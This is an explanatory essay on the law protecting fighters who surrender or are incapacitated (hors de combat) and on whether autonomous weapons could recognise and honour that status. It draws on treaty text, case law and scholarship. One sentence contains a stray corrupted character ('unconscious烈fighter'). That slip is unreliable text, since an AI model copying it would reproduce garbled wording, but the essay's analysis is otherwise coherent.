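# Can a machine recognise surrender and incapacitation, and could a test prove it?

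## What does the law protect when a fighter gives up or is disabled?

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids attacks on an enemy fighter who has surrendered, who cannot fight on because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, or whom the other side already holds. Lawyers call such a person *hors de combat*, French for "out of combat". States have accepted some version of this rule for more than a century. It has recently become a problem for engineers as well as soldiers, because some weapons now pick their own targets and may encounter people the rule protects.

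Soldiers may shoot a rifleman who is firing at them from a ditch as they advance. If a shell fragment hits him and he slumps unconscious in plain view, they may not. If he comes round half a minute later and drags his rifle towards him to fire again, he becomes a lawful target again. If he then lets go of the rifle and puts up his hands, they must stop. His legal status has changed three times while his uniform, position and side in the war have stayed the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes this body of law, observes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, that a person's status "may change within seconds".

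### The three routes and the proviso

The main treaty text is Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, which states adopted in 1977 to supplement the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The protocol applies to international conflicts. Under Article 41, a person is hors de combat if he is in the power of an adverse party, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of unconsciousness, wounds or sickness (ICRC, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, 1977). In all three cases, he must also abstain from hostile acts and not try to escape.

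Article 41 protects prisoners because they are in the enemy's power, but its protection begins before capture. A soldier who lays down his arms does not become a prisoner of war until the other side has actual control of him, and Article 41 covers him in the interval. The Case Matrix Network, an online collection of material for war crimes lawyers, quotes Michael Cottier on this interval, from a commentary on the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. It also quotes the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Article 41, in which Jean de Preux applied the same protection to an unarmed soldier surprised in his sleep by the enemy. If unusual conditions of combat make it impossible to evacuate prisoners, the captors must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. A patrol deep in hostile territory, for example, may not kill its prisoners to avoid being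 slowed down.

To surrender, a fighter must do something that the other side can recognise as surrender. The treaty does not list such acts, and on land the law requires no strict formalities, but the usual signs are raised hands and a discarded weapon.

An incapacitated fighter, meaning one who cannot defend himself because of unconsciousness, wounds or sickness, does not have to do anything to be protected. A wound alone does not protect a fighter. De Preux based the duty to hold fire on the person's inability to defend himself, and added that soldiers may fire on a wounded enemy who is preparing to shoot, however bad the injury.

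Under the proviso, a person can lose this protection. A standard commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network defines hostile acts as those showing that the person is still taking part in the battle or directly supporting it. A person who loses protection this way does not always become subject to the enemy's full right to kill. In *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a guide from the Geneva security institute DCAF, Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023) write that if someone who has already surrendered turns on his captors, the captors may use the force they reasonably need to subdue the threat, and deadly force only as a last resort.

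Article 41 prohibits only making the protected person "the object of attack". Under the Protocol, any violence against the enemy counts as an attack, even if it is defensive, so a sentry gun that fires only on people who approach a base is attacking them in the legal sense. Other rules cover harm from a strike aimed at something else. Buchan, in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (2018), points out that an attack on a lawful target may incidentally injure nearby people who have surrendered, as long as the harm is not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

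### What the attacker noticed and what he ought to have noticed

Article 41 protects a person whom the attacker has recognised as hors de combat, and also one who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. The second phrase makes the protection partly independent of the attacker's state of mind. A soldier who fires at a man whose hands are raised has no defence if anyone in his place would have seen them, even if he truly never looked.

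The words "in the circumstances" narrow the rule. Smoke, darkness, distance and speed all affect what an attacker could have seen, and the rule does not apply if nobody could have made out the gesture. Jasutis and colleagues give the example of a crew who fire an anti-aircraft gun at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before a second aircraft attacks. They conclude that the second aircraft's crew could not feasibly land and accept the surrender. They are following the United States military manual, under which an offer of surrender puts a person hors de combat only if the other side can feasibly accept it. Even without that condition, a pilot arriving at speed may have had no chance to see the raised hands.

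An attacker who arranges not to see a surrender has a weaker defence. After the Second World War, a British court tried Helmuth von Ruchteschell, who had commanded a German raider, a warship that preyed on merchant shipping. The Judge Advocate, the court's legal adviser, told its members that they could convict even if the raider had received no signal of surrender. It would be enough that von Ruchteschell had "deliberately or recklessly avoided any question of surrender" by making it impossible for the other ship to signal. The case concerned war at sea and came three decades before the Protocol, so it does not interpret Article 41. But it shows that military lawyers were already unwilling to excuse a commander who had made himself unable to see a surrender. The same reasoning could apply to a commander who uses a weapon whose sensors cannot detect one.

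### Quarter, parachutes and the states outside the Protocol

For much of history, the winner decided whether a beaten fighter lived. Buchan traces the change through medieval chivalry and the Lieber Code. Chivalry obliged knights to accept surrender from other Christian knights, but not from common soldiers or non-Christians. The Lieber Code, which Abraham Lincoln issued to Union forces in 1863, prohibited refusing "quarter", which means sparing an enemy who gives up. The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 then put two prohibitions into treaty form. Article 23(c) forbade killing or wounding an enemy who had laid down his arms, or had no means of defence left, and had "surrendered at discretion", meaning unconditionally. Article 23(d) forbade declaring that no quarter would be given.

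Read literally, Article 23(c) protects a defenceless fighter only once he has also surrendered. The 1977 drafters made incapacitation a separate ground for protection, so an unconscious fighter is protected even if he has not surrendered.

They also widened the ban on denying quarter. Article 40 of the Protocol prohibits ordering "that there shall be no survivors", threatening an adversary with this, and conducting hostilities on that basis. An order is the clearest case. In 1946 a British military court at Brunswick tried the German general Nikolaus von Falkenhorst for inciting his troops to refuse quarter to Allied commandos and to kill any they captured. The ban on conducting hostilities on this basis also covers a force that fights so as to leave no survivors without being ordered to.

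Under Article 42, nobody may attack a person who has parachuted from an aircraft in distress while he is descending. If he lands in territory that the enemy controls, the enemy must give him a chance to surrender before attacking, unless he is evidently engaging in a hostile act. The article does not protect airborne troops, so two people under similar parachutes are treated differently depending on why each left the aircraft. De Preux compared the descending airman to someone who has lost consciousness, and wrote that the law assumes he intends to surrender until he has had an opportunity to make his intention known. He therefore does not have to signal surrender while he has no means of doing so.

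A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Israel and India are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Customary law fills most of this gap. It consists of practices that states widely follow in the belief that the law requires them, and it generally binds states whatever treaties they have signed. Buchan reports that by about 1900 most legal writers recognised a customary duty to spare those who surrender unconditionally. The ICRC later undertook a study to record all of customary humanitarian law, and Henckaerts lists the resulting rules in *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* (2005). Rule 46 repeats the ban on denial of quarter, Rule 47 protects persons hors de combat, and Rule 48 protects people parachuting from an aircraft in distress during their descent. All three apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The study is evidence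 of the law rather than a source of it, but it draws on broad state practice. Israel's 2006 military manual, which Buchan quotes, calls it "absolutely forbidden in the strongest terms" to attack a combatant who has surrendered.

Rule 47 follows Article 41 closely, with the same three routes and proviso, and adds shipwreck to the causes of defencelessness. But it prohibits attacking persons "who are recognized as hors de combat" and has no counterpart to Article 41's "should be recognized". A state outside the Protocol could therefore argue that its duty is limited to what its forces actually noticed. That argument would be harder to make if its forces had deliberately avoided noticing, given the advice to the court in the von Ruchteschell trial.

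### Why the law spares them

The law of war permits violence because it helps to defeat the enemy. Killing a fighter who has given up or is unconscious serves no military need, because that fighter is no longer a threat. Buchan links this to a principle of humanity, arguing that killing someone who has left the fight is an affront to human dignity that no military gain offsets.

The other reason for protecting fighters who surrender is that it encourages others to do the same. Fighters who expect to be killed either way have nothing to gain by stopping. Buchan argues that without a legal guarantee of safety, they would fight to the death and wars would last longer. A commander therefore has a selfish motive for sparing prisoners, since the next garrison may hear of it and surrender.

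This argument about incentives does not apply to an unconscious烈fighter, who cannot choose whether to surrender, so his protection has to rest on humanity and the lack of military need to attack him. For everyone else, the argument works only if fighters believe they will be spared when they surrender. An attack on one surrendering soldier may lead many others to keep fighting. Fake surrender, a form of perfidy (betraying an enemy's trust in a legal protection), also damages trust because it gives soldiers reason to doubt real surrenders.

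### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once it is activated. It attacks when its sensor readings match a target profile, which is a general pattern of features such as shape, heat or movement. The technology can be crude. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions and the guns that defend ships against missiles. A drone that steers itself to a target chosen by its pilot is not an autonomous weapon. According to the ICRC, militaries today typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, usually with a human supervisor who can intervene.

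When such a weapon is used against people, the user makes a legal judgement on activating it, but the strike comes later, against someone the user has not picked out and may never see. All three of the rifleman's changes of status could happen in between. Sensors may also fail to distinguish one status from another. The campaign group Article 36 argued in a 2019 policy note, *Targeting people*, that "hors de combat" is a fluid legal category whose important features sensors do not easily capture. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and another about to shoulder one and attack. The two movements could produce similar sensor readings. Both organisations want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and neither offers these points as a measurement of what any particular system can do. The points do establish that a profile meaning roughly "armed human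 figure" fits the rifleman at every stage of his half-minute.

An attack on someone who is hors de combat is a wrongful attack, and holding fire against someone who is still a lawful target is a mistaken sparing. Article 41 concerns only wrongful attacks, because the law permits soldiers to shoot enemy combatants but does not require them to. Mistaken sparing still endangers the weapon's own side, since the spared person may fire. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, and a weapon that never fires commits no wrongful attacks, so a figure for wrongful attacks alone is weak evidence of how well a weapon discriminates. A wrongful attack in this sense does not breach Article 41 if nobody in the circumstances could have recognised that the person was hors de combat.

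A machine could recognise a protected person, by classifying him correctly, and still fail to honour the protection, which requires holding fire for as long as he stays protected. The ICRC's paper covers both when it describes weapons that are not capable of recognising a surrendering or defenceless enemy and refraining from engaging him. In the ICRC's view, using such weapons against people, especially in swarms, may amount to denial of quarter.

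Soldiers can recognise a surrender and attack anyway. Troops obeying an order like the one in the Falkenhorst charge would have known that the commandos in front of them had given up. A machine can do the same. Its software may correctly label a man as surrendering, but the part that controls the weapon may ignore the label, or the label may arrive after the munition has left and can't be recalled. Conversely, a weapon that responds only to radar emissions will pass over a surrendering infantryman without recognising that he has surrendered.

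## What counts as a surrender?

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon told Congress that the law of war does not define precisely when a surrender takes effect or how a soldier can surrender in practice. The ICRC's teaching case *United States, Surrendering in the Persian Gulf War* reproduces the Pentagon's account.

Buchan tries to fill the gap for war on land with a three-part test drawn from military manuals and a few disputed incidents. The person must do something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight, the opposing force must reasonably be able to discern it in the circumstances, and the person must submit unconditionally to his captor. Buchan calls his conclusions tentative because most manuals do not explain how to surrender and few incidents have forced states to take a position.

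### A clear act

A person who wants to surrender must make that clear. Combatants remain lawful targets during lulls in the fighting, so one who merely stops shooting has not surrendered. Civilians do not need to surrender, since nobody may attack them, but a civilian who has joined the fighting can surrender as a soldier does.

In *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008), which Jasutis and colleagues summarise, the European Court of Human Rights held that a fighter who surrenders must put down his weapon and raise his hands, or at the very least raise his hands. The case concerned a shooting in Budapest during the 1956 uprising. Officers had their sub-machine guns trained on a group of insurgents, one of whom said that they were unarmed, but their leader, Tamás Kaszás, had a handgun in his coat. When a policeman revealed this, a quarrel broke out, Kaszás drew the gun, and the officers' side shot him.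 The Court accepted that nobody knew what he meant to do with the gun, and he may have been about to hand it over. It still held that he had not laid down his arms, because he had given no clear sign of surrender.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Article 41 sets a similar minimum. A soldier caught by surprise can surrender by raising his arms, even if he is still carrying a weapon.

Retreat does not count as surrender. In February 1991 coalition forces blocked the road north of Kuwait City with mines and bombed the Iraqi column trapped on it. The Pentagon defended the attack by arguing that nobody in the column had offered to surrender and that a retreating army can turn and fight. It cited the US Marines who retreated from the Chosin Reservoir in Korea in 1950 and, though outnumbered four to one, defeated two Chinese armies on the way out.

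Most of the Iraqis in the column abandoned their vehicles and ran into the desert. Coalition leaflets had promised that soldiers who left their vehicles would not be attacked, which in effect created a surrender signal for this one campaign. A pilot who knew only the general law could have taken a man running from a truck for a retreating soldier and a lawful target, but the leaflets gave pilots who knew about them a reason to spare him.

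### The white flag

States disagree about whether a white flag means surrender. Buchan finds that the manuals of Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a way to surrender. The United States treats it as a request to negotiate, with no other legal meaning. Canada and Côte d'Ivoire instruct their forces that it does not necessarily express an intention to surrender. According to the United Kingdom's manual, the flag's only legal meaning is a wish to communicate, but in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or a small party show it during an action.

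The two readings often lead to the same conduct at first. People who cross the battlefield to negotiate are also immune from attack, so a soldier who shoots the bearer of a white flag is usually in the wrong either way. The readings differ over who should move next. If the flag means surrender, the other side may walk over to collect prisoners, but if it means a wish to talk, the people who raised it have to come forward.

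This difference may have caused three deaths at Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War. Some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender, and enemy fire killed all three. A US Army legal deskbook, which Buchan quotes, calls the incident disputed and suggests that one group of Argentines was trying to surrender while another was not. The killings would arguably have been treachery if the men who raised the flag had fired, but not if others had fired without knowing about the flag.

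ParaData, an archive of Britain's airborne forces, gives a different version in its entry for the lieutenant, Jim Barry. According to the entry, the Argentines thought Barry had come to surrender, while he thought they wanted to surrender, and friendly fire from Darwin Hill added to the confusion. The entry is a short memorial note and does not settle what happened. In both versions, every man involved could have acted in good faith on what he could see. A flag covers only the people who raise it and those they can speak for, and an observer across a field cannot tell from the flag who those people are.

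### Tanks, ships and aircraft

Infantry can signal surrender by dropping their rifles, but a tank crew or a pilot has to do it in some other way. *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), lists several of these customary signals and examines whether autonomous weapons could recognise them. The table combines his list with those of Buchan and of Jasutis and colleagues.

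| Setting | Usual signs of surrender | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | Weapon on the ground and hands raised | Buchan |
| Tank crew | Turret reversed or gun turned away, hatches open, crew on top of the tank or beside it | Sparrow; Jasutis and colleagues |
| Surface ship | Flag lowered; signals by flags and lights | Buchan; Sparrow |
| Submarine | Message by underwater telephone, or surfacing under a white flag with the crew on deck or in boats | Sparrow |
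| Aircraft | Wings waggled with the cockpit open; or a radio message, weapons jettisoned and landing gear down | Buchan; Jasutis and colleagues |

The entry for aircraft is the least certain. The ICRC's 1987 commentary describes waggling the wings as a generally accepted sign of surrender, but Jasutis and colleagues find no universal standard for aircrew, and Sparrow finds no widely agreed way to surrender in combat between aircraft.

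By custom, tank crews signal surrender with a combination of actions. On 29 January 1991 Iraqi tanks entered the Saudi town of Khafji with their turrets reversed, and swung their guns forward only as the fighting began. Some journalists suspected a fake surrender. The Pentagon rejected this in a passage that the *Digest of United States Practice in International Law* (2005) reprints, because a reversed turret is not in itself a recognised sign of surrender. The Pentagon's position is compatible with Sparrow's description, in which the crew also open the hatches and climb out. But a gunner who had learned to treat a reversed turret alone as surrender would have spared tanks that were about to attack him.

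Whole formations can also signal surrender. The Los Angeles Times' *How to Surrender* listed steps Iraqi forces could take to show they were standing down: switching off air defence radars, announcing it by radio, pulling camouflage nets off their tanks and walking into the open. The allies' airborne listening posts would have detected at once that a radar had been switched off, but a rifleman on the ground would not. Whether a signal is clear therefore depends partly on the intended recipient's equipment.

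### What the opponent could discern

A soldier can give a proper sign of surrender that nobody on the other side could have noticed. The Pentagon's report treats this as a question of reasonableness. A soldier who fights until the last possible moment risks his attackers not seeing his surrender, not understanding it, or not being able to stop their assault in time.

The report applied this to the assault on the Iraqi trenches in 1991. Tanks and earthmovers of the US 1st Infantry Division drove along the trench lines and filled them in with ploughs, burying some of the men inside. Hundreds of others surrendered during the operation. Buchan writes that the buried soldiers had sought to surrender. The Pentagon denied that the operation had involved any offer of surrender, and added that fighting from a fortified position does not show an intention to give up. If Buchan is right, the case depends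 on whether the drivers could reasonably have noticed the soldiers' attempt to surrender. In its discussion questions, the ICRC asks whether a method that makes surrender almost impossible in practice amounts to denial of quarter. The reasonableness test alone does not answer that, because it takes the method of attack as given.

Buchan requires attackers to make some effort to recognise surrender. Someone attacking at speed and at night may have no realistic chance of seeing raised hands. But a commander who has the enemy pinned down may have to use any night-vision goggles or binoculars he has to hand before opening fire, as long as the delay does not compromise the military objective. He cannot use poor visibility as an excuse if he could easily have overcome it.

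### Submission

After signalling surrender, a person has to do as he is told. Buchan reads state practice as meaning that someone who refuses a reasonable order to kneel, stand still or keep his hands in view has not submitted, and the other side may attack him again. Captors may not order him into danger or tell him to break the law and then treat his refusal as a hostile act.

During the Falklands war, the head of Britain's Army Legal Services advised on a situation much like Goose Green. If some of the enemy had surrendered while others were still firing, British troops could stay where they were and order the surrendering men to come to them. Men who refused would lose their protection, unless obeying would expose them to crossfire. Under that advice, Barry had no duty to walk forward.

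Compliance can be as hard to interpret as the original sign of surrender. Jasutis and colleagues set an exercise in which forty soldiers lay down their weapons 200 metres from a trench and walk towards it. At 50 metres, twenty of them break into a run. They may be charging, or running from their own side, which has started shooting at deserters. According to the guide, it matters whether anyone told them to walk slowly. If the context suggests a trick, the defenders may fire on the runners, but they must judge the other twenty separately.

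### No duty to offer a chance

Since the burden lies on the person surrendering, attackers do not normally have to invite a surrender before they open fire, even if they heavily outgun the enemy, so an ambush is lawful. The exception is an airman who parachutes from an aircraft in distress, because Article 42 entitles him to a chance to surrender once he lands.

Human rights law, by contrast, allows a state to use force only where this is necessary and proportionate at that moment. Buchan concludes that in most situations the state would first have to call on the person to surrender and find out whether he will. In 1982 the UN Human Rights Committee found against Colombia after its police killed members of an armed group without warning them or giving them any chance to surrender.

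This has had little effect in wars between states. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the right to life continues in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary, and states have followed that fairly uniformly. Decisions about civil wars contradict one another. Buchan reports growing support among scholars for a test based on control. Under this test, human rights law should govern if government forces could arrest a rebel without much fear that other rebels would interfere, and they must then try to take him alive. They would have to demand the surrender of a gunman alone in a house in a government-held city, but not of the same man in a trench under fire. States have been slower than scholars to accept this test.

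### Surrendering to a force that cannot take prisoners

The Pentagon described surrender as involving both an offer by one side and an ability to accept it on the other. Taken strictly, this would mean that nobody could surrender to a force that cannot hold prisoners. Sparrow attributes a similar view to the military ethicist Stephen Coleman, that surrender requires a unit able to take effective control of the people giving up. On that view, an autonomous weapon with no troops nearby could never receive a surrender. Sparrow denies that this would remove the need for such a weapon to recognise one.

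Other lawyers separate holding fire from taking custody. Buchan notes that the rule does not require anyone to detain people who have surrendered. Jasutis and colleagues repeat the US military's feasibility condition in one part of their guide but reject it in another. There they write that a fighter who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender is out of the fight, whether or not the enemy finds it feasible to accept. They cite a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, under which a unit that cannot escort its prisoners to a camp must release them unharmed, even though they may rejoin the enemy. Rejecting the condition fits the text of Article 41 better, since the article does not mention acceptance and requires captors to release prisoners they cannot evacuate.

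In *The Obligation to Accept Surrender* (1993), Horace Robertson asked what an officer must do when the signs of surrender are ambiguous or mixed. His case study was a US raid on oil platforms off Kuwait on the night of 18 January 1991. According to a Navy inquiry reported in the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Copters Told to Fire on Iraqis Who Appeared to Surrender*, 1991), helicopters surveyed the platforms six to eight hours before the attack. Several crew members reported two Iraqi soldiers, on separate platforms, waving a light piece of cloth. The commander of the frigate *Nicholas* found the reports contradictory and concluded that there was no "general surrender". He told his subordinates not to pass the reports to higher command, which might have delayed the raid. The attack on nine platforms killed five Iraqis and wounded three, and the Americans took 23 prisoners.

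The inquiry concluded that the commander had shown extremely poor judgment but had not broken the rules of war. It found no evidence that the garrison would have surrendered as a group, and only one of the 23 prisoners had mentioned trying to surrender. Kuwaiti officers had also warned the commander that Iraqi troops on oil rigs had faked surrenders in an earlier war.

A "general surrender" was the wrong thing to look for, because the law protects each person who gives up, whatever his comrades do. If the two men had surrendered, the Americans could still lawfully have attacked the other soldiers and the platforms, but they could not have aimed at those two and would have had to weigh the risk to them. The cloth may not have been enough, particularly under the American reading of the white flag. But the commander had hours to find out more, and Buchan's duty to check is strongest when there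 is time to do so. The commander feared, though, that more flights would alert the Iraqis. He could not claim that he had no means of accepting a surrender. The helicopter crews who saw the cloth could not have taken anyone prisoner on the spot, but the force they belonged to captured 23 men that night.

The second case comes from a US military log that WikiLeaks released in 2010 and the news site Common Dreams (2010) printed. In 2007 the crew of an Apache helicopter in Iraq fired on a truck carrying two suspected insurgents. The men got out "wanting to surrender", then got back into the truck and drove north. The crew received clearance to attack, and a military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets. A missile missed, the men ran for shelter, and the crew eventually killed both.

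Adam Roberts, a British scholar of the laws of war whom Buchan quotes, called the lawyer's advice "dogmatic and wrong". He argued that people on the ground can surrender to aircraft if they do so clearly and unequivocally. Logan Nye's *That time Iraqi soldiers surrendered to a hovering Apache* describes a helicopter crew accepting a surrender in 1991, and the US Navy chronology on GulfLINK, an official archive, records Iraqi soldiers surrendering to a drone in the same war. Channel 4, the British broadcaster, quoted an American military legal text that allows a fighter to surrender by any means that communicates the intent to give up. It also reported that journalists had found numerous logs in which US aircraft appeared to shoot people who were trying to surrender.

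Buchan's summary of the case leaves out the men's return to the truck. This matters because driving away could count as an attempt to escape, which ends the protection. That argument might have justified the second attack, but the lawyer relied on a broader claim, under which the men would have been lawful targets even if they had stood beside the truck with their hands up. It is also unclear what they would have had to do to submit, since the published log records no order from the helicopter.

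### An act that changes a person's status

According to Sparrow, a person who surrenders intends three things: to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control, to signal this so that others perceive it, and to make it negligent or unreasonable for them not to perceive it.

Sparrow thinks the last of these is needed because surrender is a "performative" act. The term comes from the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. Someone who says "I promise" in the right setting thereby makes a promise. Austin called the requirements for success felicity conditions. A man who goes through a wedding ceremony while already married, for example, does not marry anyone. On Sparrow's account, raising one's hands under the right conditions likewise makes a person someone whom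 the enemy may no longer attack, rather than reporting a change of status that has already happened.

This account explains why the law can blame an attacker who failed to notice a surrender. If the act itself changes the person's status, the change does not depend on the attacker's agreement. The account is less convincing as psychology. A terrified conscript who throws up his hands is probably not thinking about what it would be negligent for others to miss, but the law still protects him. The third intention is better understood as a description of the gesture's purpose.

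Sparrow also treats a genuine intent to stop fighting as the most obvious felicity condition. For Austin, however, a person who promises without meaning to keep his word has abused the practice but has still promised. The law is closer to Austin's view, since protection under Article 41 depends on what a person expresses and how he then behaves, not on whether he means it. Buchan therefore describes the sign of surrender as creating a presumption of protection, which later conduct can rebut. Fake surrenders make that presumption harder to rely on, but they do not change the legal test.

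### Reading minds or knowing conventions

Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender fundamentally means recognising an intention. The signs vary between countries and types of unit, and the two sides in a war may understand them differently. Humans can still recognise surrender because evolution has made them very good at working out what other people intend, an ability he expects machines to find extremely hard to match. Julia Kryńska is more optimistic in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Rule of Surrender* (2019). A machine would need to understand that laying down arms is a sign of surrender. Since smartphones can already tell faces apart, she does not think that getting a machine to stop an attack when it sees a discarded weapon is an insurmountable challenge.

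Her comparison with phones is weak, because the owner of a phone holds it up to his face and wants it to work. But her assumption that an observer can look for an agreed sign has more legal support than Sparrow allows. The judges in *Korbely* decided the case without knowing what Kaszás intended. Lowering a naval flag is a convention that a lookout can learn from a book. The law requires a clear sign partly so that soldiers don't have to guess each other's intentions.

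Conventions don't settle the harder cases. At Goose Green the two sides may have read the same scene in opposite ways. The watchers over the oil platforms saw a sign from two men and had to decide what it meant for the rest. The defenders in the exercise with forty prisoners have to work out why twenty of them are running. In these cases the observer lacks some ordinary information, such as what orders somebody gave or what a leaflet promised. Even if he had all of it, he would still have to work out what these people are trying to do.

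The law does not limit surrender to a list of approved gestures. Article 41 protects anyone who, in the circumstances, should be recognised as surrendering, and Buchan's test is what a reasonable combatant would have discerned. That standard assumes a human ability to make sense of other people. A machine that could recognise every convention in the manuals, but no other sign of surrender, could still attack someone whose surrender a reasonable combatant would have understood.

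## When is a wounded or powerless fighter out of the fight?

A fighter has to signal surrender, but an incapacitated fighter may give no signal. A man knocked out by a blast may still be gripping his rifle. An attacker has to judge his state from how he looks and moves, which can mislead. The ICRC notes that a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in unbearable pain, or move towards the enemy line to surrender and get medical care. From a distance, a soldier who is waving his arms or coming closer can look as if he is still fighting.

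Under the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, wounded people who seek protection should make their condition clear if they can. Unconscious people cannot do this. Major Adam Reitz, an Air Force lawyer who teaches at the US Army's school for military lawyers, discusses the manual's guidance in the Lieber Institute's *Hors De Combat* (2024). He argues that soldiers should presume that a clearly wounded enemy is out of the fight.

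### How severe the wound must be

Article 41's threshold is inability to defend oneself. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 sets a lower threshold for a related status, the "wounded and sick". It forbids attempts on their lives and requires whoever finds them to care for them. Chatham House, the London policy institute, explains that people have this status if they need medical assistance and refrain from hostile acts, however slight the injury. The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the Convention, quoted in *Wounded Combatants, Military Medical Personnel, and the Dilemma of Collateral Risk*, also treats the need for care as the deciding factor.

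A soldier with a broken wrist who has stopped fighting to look for a medic meets the Convention's definition but might not meet Article 41's, because he could still fire a pistol with his other hand. If both rules apply to him, the severity of his wound matters less than whether he has stopped fighting.

Under the American manual's stricter formula, a person must be "wholly disabled from fighting". Reitz objects that, on one reading, a man with a gunshot wound who could still throw a punch would never qualify. He wants the Pentagon to replace the phrase with Article 41's wording, which an earlier review by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted as a restatement of existing law.

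Reitz illustrates the problem with a classroom exercise. A bullet hits an advancing infantryman in the thigh. He drops his weapon, reaches into his first aid kit, screams for a medic and shouts that he is going to die. When the man is an enemy, the vocal majority of students say they may attack him, usually because his gun is close by. When the instructors make him an American, the majority say he is out of the fight. Reitz gives no counts, and sympathy for their own side could explain the students' answers just as well as the manual's wording does. Still, the students are military lawyers, and they reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Reitz himself considers the man protected until he reaches for the weapon.

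Reitz also proposes signs for soldiers to look for. A sucking chest wound, a lost limb, a wound that takes all of a person's attention, or a dropped weapon with both hands in view suggests that the person is out of the fight. Holding a weapon, hiding a hand or directing other soldiers' movements suggests the opposite. These signs suit wounded people who are conscious, but an unconscious man who has fallen face down on his rifle, with his hands beneath him, would show signs of still being in the fight.

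### Four soldiers after a shell burst

Suppose a shell lands among four soldiers, and an enemy patrol arrives a minute later. One soldier is unconscious, one has a shattered leg and is reaching for his rifle, one is crawling, and one is unhurt but playing dead.

An unconscious soldier is out of the fight even if he is holding a weapon, because he cannot use it. A soldier reaching for his rifle is a lawful target, however badly his leg is wounded, because he is preparing to shoot. On Reitz's account, a wounded soldier who could reach a weapon is a lawful target only if he tries to get it.

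The crawling soldier is harder to judge because a lot depends on where he is going. If he is crawling towards a rifle, he is preparing to fight. If he is coming towards the patrol, he may want help. If he is heading for his own lines, he may be trying to escape, which would end his protection under the wording of Article 41. The Case Matrix Network reads the escape condition more narrowly, as covering only people who are in the enemy's power or have offered to surrender. This makes sense, since a man who hasn't been captured has no captor to escape from. On that reading, crawling to his own medics would not end his protection, but his ability to crawl might be evidence that he could still defend himself.

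A soldier playing dead is unwounded and has not offered to surrender, so a patrol that sees through the act may attack him unless it already has him in its power. If he is waiting to shoot whoever comes to help him, he is preparing perfidy. But the patrol may be unable to tell him from the unconscious soldier beside him. Shooting both would protect the patrol from an ambush, but it might kill a man who cannot move. Whether that breaches Article 41 depends on what the patrol should have recognised from where it stood.

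### The sleeping soldier

An army may legally bomb a barracks at night and kill the soldiers asleep inside, but it may not shoot a soldier whom a blast has knocked unconscious, although he is no more helpless than they were. The philosophers Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, take this as a sign that lawyers' understanding of hors de combat status is not fully coherent.

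The purpose of force in war can explain much of the difference. Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, traces the modern limits on force to the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, under which the only legitimate aim is to weaken the enemy's military forces. Disabling their soldiers is enough to achieve that aim. The blast has already disabled the unconscious man, whereas the sleeper is still a working member of his army, resting so that he can fight tomorrow, and a shout would wake him. De Preux's commentary fits this explanation because it bases the protection of the wounded on "the fact of being struck down" as well as on their inability to defend themselves.

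This explanation is incomplete. A concussed man may be back on his feet within a minute, sooner than a heavy sleeper would be. The law classifies people by the kind of condition they are in, not by how long they will stay harmless. That makes the rule easier for soldiers to apply, but an image of two motionless bodies may not show which kind of condition each is in.

The barracks example seems to contradict De Preux's view that an unarmed soldier surprised in his sleep is protected. The two are consistent if the sleeper is protected because he is in the enemy's power. A patrol standing over his bed can take him prisoner but a bomber crew cannot, so the same sleeping man can be protected from the patrol and still be a lawful target for the bomber.

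### One platoon, two tank brigades

Umbrello and Wood build a general theory on this kind of difference. They imagine a coalition tank brigade crossing the desert in the 1991 Gulf War, far from civilians and friendly infantry. It meets an Iraqi platoon on foot. The tank crews can see rifles through their sights, but no anti-tank weapons and no radio to call for help. The crews could drive on, or disarm, capture or kill the Iraqis, all without risk.

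The Iraqis are healthy and armed, and have shown no wish to surrender. Umbrello and Wood argue that they are still hors de combat in relation to these tanks, because Iraqi fire would have no effect on them.

In a variant of the case, the brigade is escorting coalition infantry. The Iraqis now face a stronger force and are, if anything, more defenceless. But they can kill the foot soldiers, so both the infantry and the tanks may lawfully attack them. On this view, a fighter is out of the fight only when he is powerless, meaning that he can do nothing to harm his enemy. Being defenceless is not enough, which is why aircraft supporting ground troops may attack men who cannot shoot back at them. The ICRC's 1987 commentary describes a "defenceless adversary" as hors de combat, and Umbrello and Wood would change "defenceless" to "powerless".

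Under the proposed protection, the tank crews only have to refrain from attacking the Iraqis. They need not capture them or supply them with anything. In return, the Iraqis have to obey the crews' orders. If they are told to throw down their rifles so that the tanks can drive over the weapons, those who refuse lose their protection.

### A standard for each weapon

If this argument is right, the same infantryman could be a lawful target for one autonomous weapon and protected from another. A lightly armoured drone will often meet people who can damage it, while a heavily armoured ground robot will meet many who cannot. Umbrello and Wood conclude that each weapon will probably need its own standard for deciding who is out of the fight.

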